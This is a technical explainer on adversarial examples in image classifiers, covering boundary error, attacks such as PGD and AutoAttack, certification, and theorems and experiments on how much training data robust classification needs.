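# How the amount and distribution of training data affect the prevalence of adversarial examples in deployed classifiers

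## What it means for an input to lie near a decision boundary

A classifier is a computer program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "cat" or "truck" for a photograph, or "spam" or "not spam" for an email. Most classifiers now in use learn to do this from labelled examples. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately changed, within a stated limit, so that the classifier gets it wrong although its true class is the same. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 77 papers on training data and robustness, gives the example of a stop sign with small alterations that a recognition system labels as a speed-limit sign. How many of a classifier's inputs can be changed in this way depends partly on how many training examples there were, where they lay among the possible inputs, how accurately they were labelled,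 and how closely they resembled the inputs the classifier receives in use.

### Distance to the boundary

An image classifier treats each image as a list of numbers. Images in CIFAR-10, a standard research set of colour photographs in ten classes, are 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. The classifier computes a score for every class at that point and outputs the class with the highest score. Its decision boundary is the set of points where the output changes from one class to another. With only two classes, a single score f(x) is enough. It is positive for one class and negative for the other, and the boundary is the set of points where f(x) = 0.

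The margin of a correctly classified input, also called the minimum distortion or robust radius, is its distance to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) treats this distance as the worst-case measure of a single decision's robustness. The attacker's perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. An input has an adversarial example within this budget if its margin is no larger than ε; otherwise, no attack within the budget can succeed.

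Two measures of distance are common. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single feature of the input, which for an image means any single colour value. The ℓ2 distance is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, or limits on the distance, are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, and they permit different attacks. The ℓ∞ budget lets an attacker shift all 3,072 values by about 3% of their range, a change with an ℓ2 length of up to 1.74, which exceeds the ℓ2 budget. The ℓ2 budget lets an attacker change one value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. Any figure for the share of vulnerable inputs therefore holds only for a particular measure and budget.

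The budget must also be small enough that the change does not alter the input's true class. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into the same uniform grey. No classifier could withstand such an attack, so failing to withstand it is not a defect.

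### Standard accuracy, robust accuracy and boundary error

Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right whatever change within the budget an attacker makes. The gap between them is the boundary error, and Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, gave it a formal definition. For two classes, with the label Y equal to +1 or −1, they define three error rates:

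$$R_{\text{nat}} = \Pr\big(f(X)\,Y \le 0\big)$$

$$R_{\text{rob}} = \Pr\big(\text{some } X' \text{ within } \varepsilon \text{ of } X \text{ has } f(X')\,Y \le 0\big)$$

$$R_{\text{bdy}} = \Pr\big(X \text{ lies within } \varepsilon \text{ of the boundary and } f(X)\,Y > 0\big)$$

An input can enter the robust error in only two ways. Either the classifier gets it wrong to begin with, so that the attacker need not change anything, or the classifier gets it right but the boundary lies within reach. No input does both, so the robust error is the sum of the natural error and the boundary error. Subtracting from one gives the form that Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, use:

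robust accuracy = standard accuracy − boundary error

Boundary error is the share of all inputs that a classifier gets right but that an attacker could alter so that it gets them wrong. It is therefore a natural measure of how common adversarial examples are.

Standard accuracy alone puts no useful limit on how many inputs lie near a decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues show this with a toy example in which inputs are spread evenly along a line, and the line is divided into intervals of length ε whose true classes alternate. A classifier that follows the intervals exactly makes no natural errors, but every input is within ε of a boundary, so its boundary error is 100% and its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always predicts "positive" has no boundary, so although it is wrong half the time, its robust accuracy is 50%. The example is contrived, because moving an input by ε often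 changes its true class while the formal definition keeps the original label, but it proves that a classifier can be perfectly accurate and still be vulnerable at every input.

Real image classifiers can come close to that extreme. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, includes for comparison an undefended CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% standard accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy at 8/255, which means an attacker can flip every answer it gets right. Defended models do better. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, averaged the 98 robust models on the same leaderboard track and found 87.49% standard accuracy and 53.44% robust accuracy, a boundary error of 34 percentage points. For 20 models tested with the Euclidean budget of 0.5, the averages were 91.79% and 76.36%, a boundary error of about 15 points. The two groups contain different models, but much of the difference in boundary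 error probably comes from the budget, since Bunzel regards the Euclidean one as the weaker threat.

Many papers instead report an attack success rate, which is the share of correctly classified inputs that a given attack turns into errors. Unlike boundary error, this rate depends on the attack used, and its denominator excludes inputs that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. If the attack succeeds whenever an allowed perturbation can cause an error, the success rate equals the boundary error divided by the standard accuracy.

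Boundary error is the share of all inputs that an attack turns from right to wrong, while the success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs, so the two measures can rank classifiers differently. The top model on the RobustBench list has 93.68% standard accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, which gives a boundary error of 20.0 points and a success rate of 21.3%. A much weaker model lower on the list has 44.73% standard accuracy and 32.64% robust accuracy. Its boundary error is only 12.1 points, because it classifies so few inputs correctly before the attack, but its success rate is 27.0%. Comparisons of boundary error therefore need to include standard accuracy.

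### A worked example

Suppose each input has a signed distance to the boundary, positive when the classifier gets the input right and negative when it gets it wrong. Suppose also that these distances follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The classifier is wrong when the distance is below zero, which is two standard deviations below the mean. This happens for about 2.3% of inputs, so standard accuracy is about 97.7%.

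If the attacker has a budget of 0.5, the inputs at risk are those with a distance between 0 and 0.5, which make up another 4.4% of the total. Robust accuracy is then 93.3%. An attack that succeeds on every at-risk input has a success rate of 4.5%, because 97.7% of inputs were classified correctly before the attack and 4.4/97.7 is 4.5%.

Doubling the budget to 1 raises the boundary error to 13.6%, roughly three times as much, because the curve climbs steeply as it leaves the tail. A budget of 2 brings it to 47.7%. Halving every distance while leaving the budget at 0.5 has the same effect as doubling the budget: the boundary error rises to 13.6% and standard accuracy stays at 97.7%. Two classifiers with identical test scores can therefore differ threefold in how many of their inputs are vulnerable. (A shift of the whole curve towards zero, such as a change in deployment traffic might cause,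 would raise the ordinary errors as well.)

Computing an input's exact distance to the decision boundary of a large network is usually infeasible, so researchers either search for adversarial examples near that input or try to prove that there are none.

### Searching: projected gradient descent and AutoAttack

The basic search method is projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker takes the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and computes its gradient with respect to the input, which gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. In the ℓ∞ version the attacker moves every feature one small step α up or down according to the sign of the gradient. If the result has strayed outside the budget, a projection Π brings it back to the nearest permitted point. Then the process repeats:

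$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign} \nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)$$

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters and y for the true label. The fast gradient sign method takes a single full-size step of this kind.

Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attacker relying on gradients would do much better. The estimate of a model's robustness still depends a good deal on how hard the attacker searches. One of their defended CIFAR-10 models kept 56.1% accuracy under the single-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty.

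PGD is also the engine of adversarial training, the most widely used defence. Ordinary training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss on unaltered inputs. Adversarial training reduces the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big( \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big)$$

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the trainer solves the outer minimization. In practice, the trainer takes a batch of examples, runs PGD on each against the current classifier, and updates the parameters on the altered inputs with their original labels. The trainer has to run the attack again for each batch because every update moves the boundary. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven PGD steps per update, which multiplies the computation needed for training. Their network classified 87.3%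 of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same kind of network under ordinary training. Across 96 robust CIFAR-10 models, Bunzel reports an average drop in standard accuracy of 7.6 points, with each model compared to an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture.

When an attack misses, the evaluator counts a vulnerable input as safe, so robust accuracy measured by attack can be too high but never too low. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, identified two weaknesses in PGD. Its step size is fixed, and the results depend heavily on the size chosen. Its usual loss, cross-entropy, also goes flat when the classifier is extremely confident, so the gradient rounds to zero and gives the attack no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a network's scores by a large constant can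 cause this without changing any of its decisions. Wu and colleagues found that shrinking the scores also weakens PGD, because the attack then pushes in nearly the same direction at every step. In their tests on networks trained with unequal class sizes, one method of rescaling the final layer raised robust accuracy from 29.3% to 39.1% under PGD, but only from 28.15% to 28.23% under a stronger attack.

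Croce and Hein built that stronger attack, AutoAttack, as a remedy. It combines four searches with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one of them with a loss that rescaling does not affect. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, works by random trial and error and uses only the classifier's output scores. An input counts as broken if any of the four succeeds.

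Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published deterministic defences and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. One defence kept 89.48% accuracy under PGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0.00% under PGD with the difference-of-logits-ratio loss. The model from Mądry's group lost only 3 points against its published figure, so the group's conjecture that robustness to PGD implies robustness to other first-order attacks held up reasonably well for its own network but was a poor guide to other people's.

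*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack is still the standard tool for RobustBench six years after its release. Like any other attack, it overestimates robustness, though usually by less. RobustBench lists one model at 75.28% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, which would rank it first, but an attack adapted to the model's unusual layers lowered its accuracy to 73.10% and moved it to second place. For another entry, further searching lowered robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%.

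### Proving: certification

A certificate is a proof that no change to a given input within the budget alters the classifier's answer. Certified robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right and that have a certificate. Interval bound propagation is one simple way to obtain a certificate. It starts with the range of values that each feature could take under attack, from x − ε to x + ε. It then computes the range that each unit in the network's first layer could produce, and uses those ranges to do the same for each later layer through to the output. If the lowest possible score for the true class is above the highest possible score for every other class, no attack within the budget can succeed.

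The ranges widen at each layer because the method allows combinations of values that no actual input could produce. Some safe inputs will therefore fail the test, so certified robust accuracy is at most the true robust accuracy. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, explain that a looser proof is often the only practical one because finding the exact worst case is NP-hard, and verifiers that attempt it can take exponential time.

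In the worked example's bell curve, true robust accuracy is 93.3%. An attack that finds only half of the vulnerable inputs would overestimate it at 95.5%, and a certificate that succeeds only for inputs at least twice the budget away from the boundary would underestimate it at 84.1%. The attack gives a lower bound on boundary error, and the certificate gives an upper bound.

How far apart floor and ceiling lie depends on how the classifier learned. Melis and colleagues compared two CIFAR-10 networks of the same design at a budget of 8/255:

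| Network | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| Trained to be certifiable | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

For the certifiable network, the true robust accuracy must lie within a range of less than one point. For the adversarially trained network, the attack and the proof together only place it between about zero and 42%. The lower bound is near zero because the verifier failed to settle any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, so it is not evidence that the network is fragile. *CTBENCH* (2024) reports a more extreme case on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, where a network with 98.95% accuracy under attack had almost no certified accuracy. The true value for such networks is probably much nearer the attack's figure, since many different attacks have given similar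 figures, but this is an inference from failed searches for adversarial examples. The certifiable network's narrower range also comes with lower accuracy on unaltered images, by almost 20 points.

Comparisons between empirical robustness and certified accuracy can also mislead because the two measures use different denominators. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) tests a classifier that labels computer-network traffic, using certificates based on the classifier's outputs for many noisy copies of each input. On one data set, the attack success rate was zero, so empirical robustness was 100%, while certified accuracy was 70%. The paper attributes the gap to a cautious statistical bound from only 200 noisy copies. Some of the gap may arise because the 100% covers only inputs that the classifier originally labelled correctly, whereas the 70%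 counts all errors and abstentions as failures.

### Whether they exist, how many there are, and how hard they are to find

Discussions of adversarial examples often conflate three claims that need separate evidence. One is that adversarial examples exist for a classifier. This is a weak claim, since a single input that can be flipped establishes it. Under the bell curve above, it holds for any budget greater than zero, because some inputs always lie arbitrarily close to the boundary. It holds for both the best model on RobustBench and the undefended one.

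Boundary error measures the share of inputs that have an adversarial example. Those two models have boundary errors of about 20% and 95%. More or better training data could halve the share of inputs with adversarial examples without eliminating them.

How hard adversarial examples are to find depends on the attacker as well as the classifier. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the model and can compute its gradients, while a black-box attacker has no access to its internals. Mądry and colleagues used seven-step PGD to attack a defended CIFAR-10 model with a standard accuracy of 87.3%, varying what the attacker knew. With full access, the attack reduced accuracy to 50.0%. Accuracy was 64.2% when the altered images were prepared on a separately trained copy of the network, and 86.0% when that copy had undergone only ordinary training. The model's boundary error was the same in all three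 tests, at least 37 percentage points, but the last attack revealed only 1.3 points of it.

An attack's low success rate may mean that few inputs are vulnerable, or only that the attack was weak. Croce and Hein tested a defence with 93.79% standard accuracy that kept 71.43% accuracy against Square Attack, which uses only the model's output scores. The full ensemble of attacks reduced its accuracy to 0.26%. Any protection the defence gave came from making adversarial examples harder to find for an attacker without gradients, and almost every input still had one.

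## Why a robust classifier can need far more examples than an accurate one

Sample complexity is the number of training examples needed to reach a given accuracy. Robust accuracy is harder to achieve than standard accuracy and may take more examples. In published theorems, the number of extra examples ranges from zero to exponential in the number of features. These theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about the data and compare different things.

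### Two Gaussian classes

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied a simple classification problem. An input x has d numerical features, and its label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Inputs follow a normal distribution centred on yθ, so one class clusters around θ and the other around −θ, with independent noise of standard deviation σ in each feature. The learner has to infer θ, a vector of length √d, from n labelled examples.

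An obvious estimate is to multiply each example by its label, so that all of them point roughly along θ, and then take the average:

$$w = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i$$

The classifier multiplies each feature of a new input x by the matching weight in w, adds the products to get a score ⟨w, x⟩, and outputs the sign of the score.

The robust error of any such linear classifier has an exact formula. The classifier is right when y⟨w, x⟩ is positive. Over fresh inputs this quantity follows a normal distribution with mean ⟨w, θ⟩ and standard deviation σ‖w‖₂, where ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of w. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε lowers it fastest by moving every feature by the full ε in the harmful direction. Each move subtracts ε times the absolute value of that feature's weight, so the total loss is ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. The attack succeeds when the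 original quantity was no larger than this loss, which gives

$$R_{\text{rob}} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - \langle w,\theta\rangle}{\sigma\|w\|_2}\right)$$

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Setting ε to zero gives the standard error.

### An example with a million features

Suppose there are d = 1,000,000 features, every entry of θ is 1, and the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of σ = 15. The two class centres, θ and −θ, are only 2 apart in each feature, which is small compared with the noise. With one training example, each weight equals 1 plus an error with a standard deviation of 15.

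The million errors largely cancel in ⟨w, θ⟩, which comes to about 1,000,000. The length ‖w‖₂ is about 15,033, so σ‖w‖₂ is about 225,500. The ratio of the two is about 4.43, so one example is enough to learn a classifier with a standard classification error of about Φ(−4.43), or 5 in a million.

The absolute values of the weights do not cancel, however, and their sum, ‖w‖₁, is about 12 million. An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can therefore subtract 1.2 million from a score that averages 1 million. The robust error is about Φ(0.88), or 81%, and practically all of it is boundary error. A change of 0.1 is only 1/150 of the noise already in each feature, but it has this effect because the attacker aligns every change with the errors in the weights, to which ordinary noise is unrelated.

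More examples shrink the errors in the weights in proportion to 1/√n:

| Training examples | Standard error | Inputs that can be flipped, ε = 0.1 | Inputs that can be flipped, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 in a million | 81% | almost all |
| 2 | below 1 in a billion | 17% | almost all |
| 3 | below 1 in a billion | 1% | almost all |
| 40 | below 1 in a billion | almost none | 77% |
| 45 | below 1 in a billion | almost none | 29% |
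| 53 | below 1 in a billion | almost none | under 1% |
| 225 | below 1 in a billion | almost none | almost none |

At the smaller budget, three examples are nearly enough, and 225 are far more than the classifier needs. At the larger budget, 40 examples still leave most inputs vulnerable to attack, but adding a dozen more closes nearly all of the gap.

As long as the weights consist mostly of error, a typical weight is about 0.8σ/√n in absolute value. The attacker succeeds on most inputs if ε times this value exceeds 1, so the learner needs somewhat more than 0.64ε²σ² examples. If σ grows in proportion to the fourth root of d, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to ε²√d.

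With unlimited data w would equal θ, and the robust error at a budget of 0.1 would be Φ(−60), which is zero for any practical purpose. A robust classifier therefore exists in this model, and the shortage of examples is all that stands in the way of finding it. (Some data distributions leave inputs vulnerable even with unlimited data, which is a separate problem.)

### Bounds for averaging and for every other method

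Schmidt and colleagues proved that the averaging classifier behaves this way in general. Provided that σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4), one example gives a standard error of no more than 1% with high probability. For a robust error of no more than 1%, it is enough to have

$$n \;\ge\; c\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}$$

where c is a constant and ε is at most 1/4. Very small budgets cost nothing extra: below ¼d^(−1/4), which is about 0.008 for a million features, one example is again enough. The proof gives c = 64 only for noise up to d^(1/4)/32, or about 1 in the example, so its guarantee does not cover the σ of 15 used above.

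A cleverer method than averaging might need fewer examples, but not many fewer. When σ is proportional to d^(1/4), every learning algorithm has an expected robust error of practically one half if

$$n \;\le\; c'\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

A classifier that always gives the same answer has an error of one half. The bound holds for non-linear classifiers, even with unlimited computing power, and it matches the upper bound up to constants and a factor of log d.

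The proof treats θ as random, with every coordinate following a standard normal distribution. After seeing the training sample, the learner's knowledge of θ is again a normal distribution, and its centre μ is the average w shrunk towards zero:

$$\mu = \frac{n}{\sigma^2+n}\,w$$

Given the training data, a new positive input follows a normal distribution centred on μ, and a new negative input follows one with the same spread centred on −μ. If no coordinate of μ exceeds ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract μ from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both classes then have the same distribution, centred on zero. Whatever share of that distribution the classifier labels positive, its error rates on the two classes average 50%.

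This attacker needs the training sample but not the classifier, because one fixed change per class defeats every classifier trained on that sample. The model therefore matches real adversarial examples in this respect, since they often fool networks other than the one they were built for.

For the million-feature problem with θ random in this way, the exact form of the bound shows that no algorithm can get its expected robust error below about 45% with two examples at a budget of 0.5. With three examples the bound drops almost to zero, although averaging needs about 50. At a budget of 0.1, the bound excludes no error rate, even with a single example. The 81% figure is therefore specific to the averaging classifier, and the theorem does not rule out a better method at that budget.

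In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) found a similar square-root gap for transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer can learn a task from labelled examples placed in its input, without any change to its parameters. For simplified transformers and Gaussian classes with many features, one such example brings the standard error within a fixed distance of its lowest possible value. Bringing the robust error equally close to its own lowest value takes a number of examples proportional to √d. The noise in this model does not grow with d, but the attacker's Euclidean budget reaches almost the whole way from a class centre to the midpoint between the classes, so the theorem concerns a far stronger attack than a change of 0.1 per feature.

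### Binary features, where the extra cost disappears

Schmidt and colleagues compared the Gaussian model with a Bernoulli model, in which every feature is either +1 or −1. Each class has a pattern of signs, the opposite of the other class's, and each feature of an input agrees with its class pattern with probability ½ + τ. If τ is at least a constant times d^(−1/4), one example is again enough for a standard error of 1%.

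Suppose there are a million features, each of which agrees with its class pattern 55% of the time. A linear classifier that uses a single training example as its weights gives new inputs a score of about 10,000 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of about 1,000, so it is almost never wrong. But its million weights are all +1 or −1, so an attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.015 can subtract 15,000 from every score and flip practically every answer. Even a linear classifier that uses the true pattern as its weights fails on about half of all inputs if the attacker can change each feature by up to 0.1.

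Rounding each feature to +1 or −1 before applying the weights prevents the attack, because a change smaller than 1 cannot alter any feature's sign and rounding therefore restores the original input. A single training example is then enough for a robust error of at most 1% at any budget below 1. Without rounding, linear classifiers need on the order of ε²d/log d examples, and no number of examples helps them once the budget exceeds 3τ.

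The two models need equally few examples for standard accuracy but very different numbers for robust accuracy, so a classifier that needs few examples to be accurate may still need many to be robust. This contrast also held to some extent on real images. MNIST's handwritten digits are nearly black and white. When Schmidt and colleagues replaced the first layer of an MNIST network with a fixed thresholding layer, it reached good robust accuracy with far fewer training images. The same change made no significant difference on CIFAR-10, whose colour values are spread over the whole range.

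### The hypercube and its faint feature

In the Gaussian model the extra cost grows with the square root of the number of features. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, constructed problems in which it grows exponentially. Their "No Free Robustness" theorem states that for any training-set size n there is a family of two-class problems with these properties:

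- For each problem, some classifier has 100% robust accuracy.
- A simple learning algorithm finds a linear classifier with 100% standard accuracy on every problem in the family.
- Every learning algorithm, averaged over the family, has a robust accuracy below 51%.

The construction uses ⌈log₂ n⌉ + 7 features, which is 23 for n = 50,000 examples, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. The first 22 are each +1 or −1 at random, so they place every input at one of the 4,194,304 corners of a 22-dimensional cube. A table φ assigns a label to each corner, and each possible table defines one problem in the family. The last feature is the label multiplied by a tiny number δ.

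An ordinary classifier can predict the label without error from the sign of the last feature. An attacker with a budget of δ can set that feature to zero, so that only the corner still carries information about the label. A classifier with φ built in could still answer correctly, and it would withstand any change smaller than 1, because rounding the first 22 features undoes the change. The training sample, however, includes at most 50,000 corners, or 1.2% of them. Because the family contains every possible table, the labels of the other corners are independent of the sample, and any guess about them is right half the time on average. Average robust accuracy can therefore be no higher than 50.6%.

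Memorizing the table would eventually work, but reaching 99% robust accuracy takes about 16 million random examples, enough to cover 98% of the corners. Each additional feature of this kind doubles the number of examples needed.

Prach and Lampert also proved that exponentially many examples are enough. Suppose that all features lie between 0 and 1 and that some classifier is right on every input and everywhere within an ℓ∞ distance of δ of it, where δ is now a margin. Then inputs of different classes must be at least 2δ apart. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. If an input has a training example within δ of it and an attacker moves the input by less than δ/2, the moved input is still less than 3δ/2 from that example. It is also more than 3δ/2 from every example of another class, so the classifier's answer cannot change.

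It remains to ensure that most inputs have a training example that close. The proof divides the space into ⌈1/δ⌉^d boxes of width δ and shows that

$$n \;\ge\; 37\,\lceil 1/\delta\rceil^{d}$$

examples leave at most 1% of fresh inputs, on average, in a box without a training example. The nearest-neighbour classifier then has an average robust accuracy of at least 99% for a budget of δ/2. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 features and a δ of 8/255, the required number has more than 4,600 digits. It matches the hypercube result in that both are exponential in d, and it is of no practical use as a target for data collection.

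The hypercube result depends on averaging over every table, and almost all of them are random noise. A learner with good reason to expect a simple rule could do much better. Real labels follow rules of some kind, so the theorem proves that robust learning can be this hard, but it doesn't show that any natural task is this hard.

Prach and Lampert cite a 2021 theorem by Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri about data for which a perfectly accurate robust classifier exists. On such data, learning a robust classifier with the widest possible margin can take d times as many examples as learning an accurate one. The hypercube example shows that much smaller margins can also require many more examples.

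Li, Jin and colleagues argued in 2022 that the obstacle may be expressive power, because a robust network might have to be much larger than one that is merely accurate. Prach and Lampert note that many proofs of this kind similarly combine a rule that is hard to learn with a faint feature that reveals the answer. Lack of capacity does not seem to limit present networks on CIFAR-10, though. Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks, whose outputs never change by more than their inputs do, which allows their robustness to be certified. One of these networks reached almost perfect certified robust accuracy on the training images at a Euclidean budget of 1, but did much worse on test images. It therefore had enough capacity to fit the training images robustly, although this does not prove that it had enough for all possible images.

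### Worst-case theory, where robustness costs nothing extra

Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that when some candidate classifier is perfectly robust, robust learning needs no more examples in the worst case than ordinary learning does, up to a constant factor. This seems at first to contradict the claim that a robust classifier can need far more examples than an accurate one.

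Both work in the framework of "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning, which fixes a class of candidate classifiers in advance and bounds the number of examples that suffice for any distribution of the data. That number depends on the class's VC dimension V, the largest number of inputs that its members can label in every possible combination. If some member has no robust error, a number of examples proportional to V/η brings the learner's robust error below η at a fixed level of confidence, which is the same order that ordinary learning requires. The best earlier bound for robust learning could be exponential in V. If every member has some robust error, on the order of V/η² examples bring the learner's robust error within η of the best member's. Hanneke and Shaeiri proved this second bound without the extra logarithmic factors in Montasser's version.

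These results are consistent with the Gaussian and hypercube theorems because they compare different quantities. Schmidt and colleagues chose a distribution on which ordinary learning is exceptionally easy and asked how many more examples robustness requires. PAC theory uses the hardest distribution for each kind of learning, and on the hardest distribution ordinary learning already needs many examples. Linear classifiers with a million weights have a VC dimension of a million, so V/η is 100 million for an error of 1%. The averaging classifier in the example, by contrast, needed 3 examples at one budget and 53 at the other.

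The same explanation applies to the hypercube. A class that contains a robust classifier for every table has a VC dimension of at least 4,194,304. With only 50,000 examples, an ordinary learner would also fail if the faint feature were missing. Robust learning can therefore require many more examples even when the data happen to be easy for ordinary learning, and the PAC theorems do not rule this out.

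They also require an unusual learning algorithm. The basic step, robust empirical risk minimization, picks the class member with the fewest robust errors on the training set, and adversarial training approximates it in practice. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro showed in 2019 that choosing a single classifier this way can fail, because for some classes with a VC dimension of only 1, no algorithm that outputs a member of the class can learn robustly. The new algorithms avoid this limit by combining many classifiers. Hanneke and Shaeiri fit a classifier robustly to a random half of the training examples and take the majority vote over all possible selections.

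To see why voting helps, suppose that the classifiers trained without a particular example vote, and the vote is wrong on some permitted alteration of that example. Then at least half of those classifiers are wrong at the altered point, while every classifier trained with the example is right there. If this happened for many examples, one could tell from a classifier's errors which examples were left out of its training selection. A class of VC dimension V cannot produce enough different patterns of errors for that. The vote fails in this way on at most 60V examples, however large the training set, so the failure rate falls as the set grows.

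In practice the learner would vote over a random sample of selections, but Montasser showed that this sample may have to be large. For some classes the learner needs at least 2^(V+1) − 1 robust fits. With fewer, it can have a robust error above 20% with a probability of at least one third, no matter how many examples it has. For linear classifiers the number of fits needed is much smaller, on the order of V. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether voting among adversarially trained networks would improve their robust accuracy.

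*Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees* (Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos, 2024) derives bounds for linear and other smooth classifiers that are of the same order with and without an attacker. Its bound on robust error starts from a training loss that penalizes every example within a set distance of the decision boundary. The bound is small only if the classifier keeps most of its training data well away from the boundary, which is the hard part in the Gaussian model.

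Requiring less robustness can also reduce the number of examples needed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives a class of classifiers for which withstanding all but a small share of the possible perturbations takes no more examples than ordinary learning. The million-feature example is similar. Moving every feature up or down by 0.1 at random typically changes the one-example classifier's score by about 1,500, whereas a deliberate attack changes it by 1.2 million. The classifier withstands nearly every perturbation within the budget on nearly every input, but an attacker who can compute the right perturbation still flips its prediction on 81% of inputs.

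### How closely real images resemble these models

Schmidt and colleagues gave two reasons their lower bound might not hold for real images. The noise in real images could be smaller, relative to the differences between classes, than the model assumes. An algorithm could also have built-in assumptions that suit real images, even if it would fail for most other values of θ. Convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across the whole image, already have some assumptions of this kind, but these may not help robustness much. Prach and Lampert found that after long training, convolutional and fully connected 1-Lipschitz networks had very similar certified robust accuracy, whereas convolution is a large advantage in ordinary training.

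They also looked for the hypercube's faint feature in CIFAR-10. They split the images into principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the images vary along them, and trained networks on selected components. An ordinary network supplied the standard accuracy, and a 1-Lipschitz network the certified accuracy at a Euclidean budget of 36/255:

| Components kept | Share of variance | Standard test accuracy | Certified accuracy, training images | Certified accuracy, test images |
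|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 64% | 31% |
| 1–16 and 513–3,072 | 74% | 86% | 65% | 35% |
| All | 100% | 94% | 93% | 62% |

Components 513 to 3,072 hold only about 2% of the variance, yet an ordinary network given only these components classified 85% of test images correctly. They resemble the hypercube's last feature, which is informative but small enough for an attacker to overwrite. The first 16 components are large, like the cube's corners. Networks can fit the training set using them but generalize poorly to new images.

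The likeness is closest in the second row, where the researchers had removed the components in between. With only the first 512 components, certified test accuracy was 61%, almost the same as with all of them. Unlike the hypercube, CIFAR-10 therefore contains much information that is both robust and learnable from 50,000 images.

Prach and Lampert measured how quickly the nearest training image gets closer as the training set grows, and estimated from this that CIFAR-10 images vary in about 28 independent ways, far fewer than their 3,072 features. Even so, a nearest-neighbour classifier would need at least 10³¹ images for a typical input to have a neighbour at a Euclidean distance of about 1. The best networks on RobustBench have a robust accuracy above 70% after training on a tiny fraction of that number, so they must be using regularities in the images that nearest-neighbour distance doesn't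 capture.

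## What happens when robustly trained classifiers get more real data

Researchers have tested the effect of training-set size by training classifiers on part of a data set of real images, adding more of it, and measuring accuracy each time. Robust accuracy nearly always rises with more data, and keeps rising after standard accuracy has levelled off. The exceptions mostly involve very small training sets, or an attacker strong enough to hide much of what distinguishes the classes.

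### Training on part of a data set

Schmidt and colleagues used MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs with more than 600,000 training images. They drew random, class-balanced subsets of increasing size. Each subset contained all the smaller ones, so any change in accuracy came from adding images rather than redrawing the sample. On each subset they trained several networks, some ordinarily and some adversarially with various budgets, and attacked them all with 20 steps of PGD. They kept the best result for each combination of training-set size and test budget. The curves therefore show the best result among the tested settings for a given amount of data, and a better training method could raise them.

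On all three data sets, classifiers needed far more images to reach a given accuracy under attack than to reach it without an attack. Only SVHN was large enough to show the curves levelling off, and its standard accuracy stopped rising well before its robust accuracy did. Between those two points, extra images improved robust accuracy only by reducing the boundary error. A developer who tracked only standard accuracy would have concluded that more data was no longer useful.

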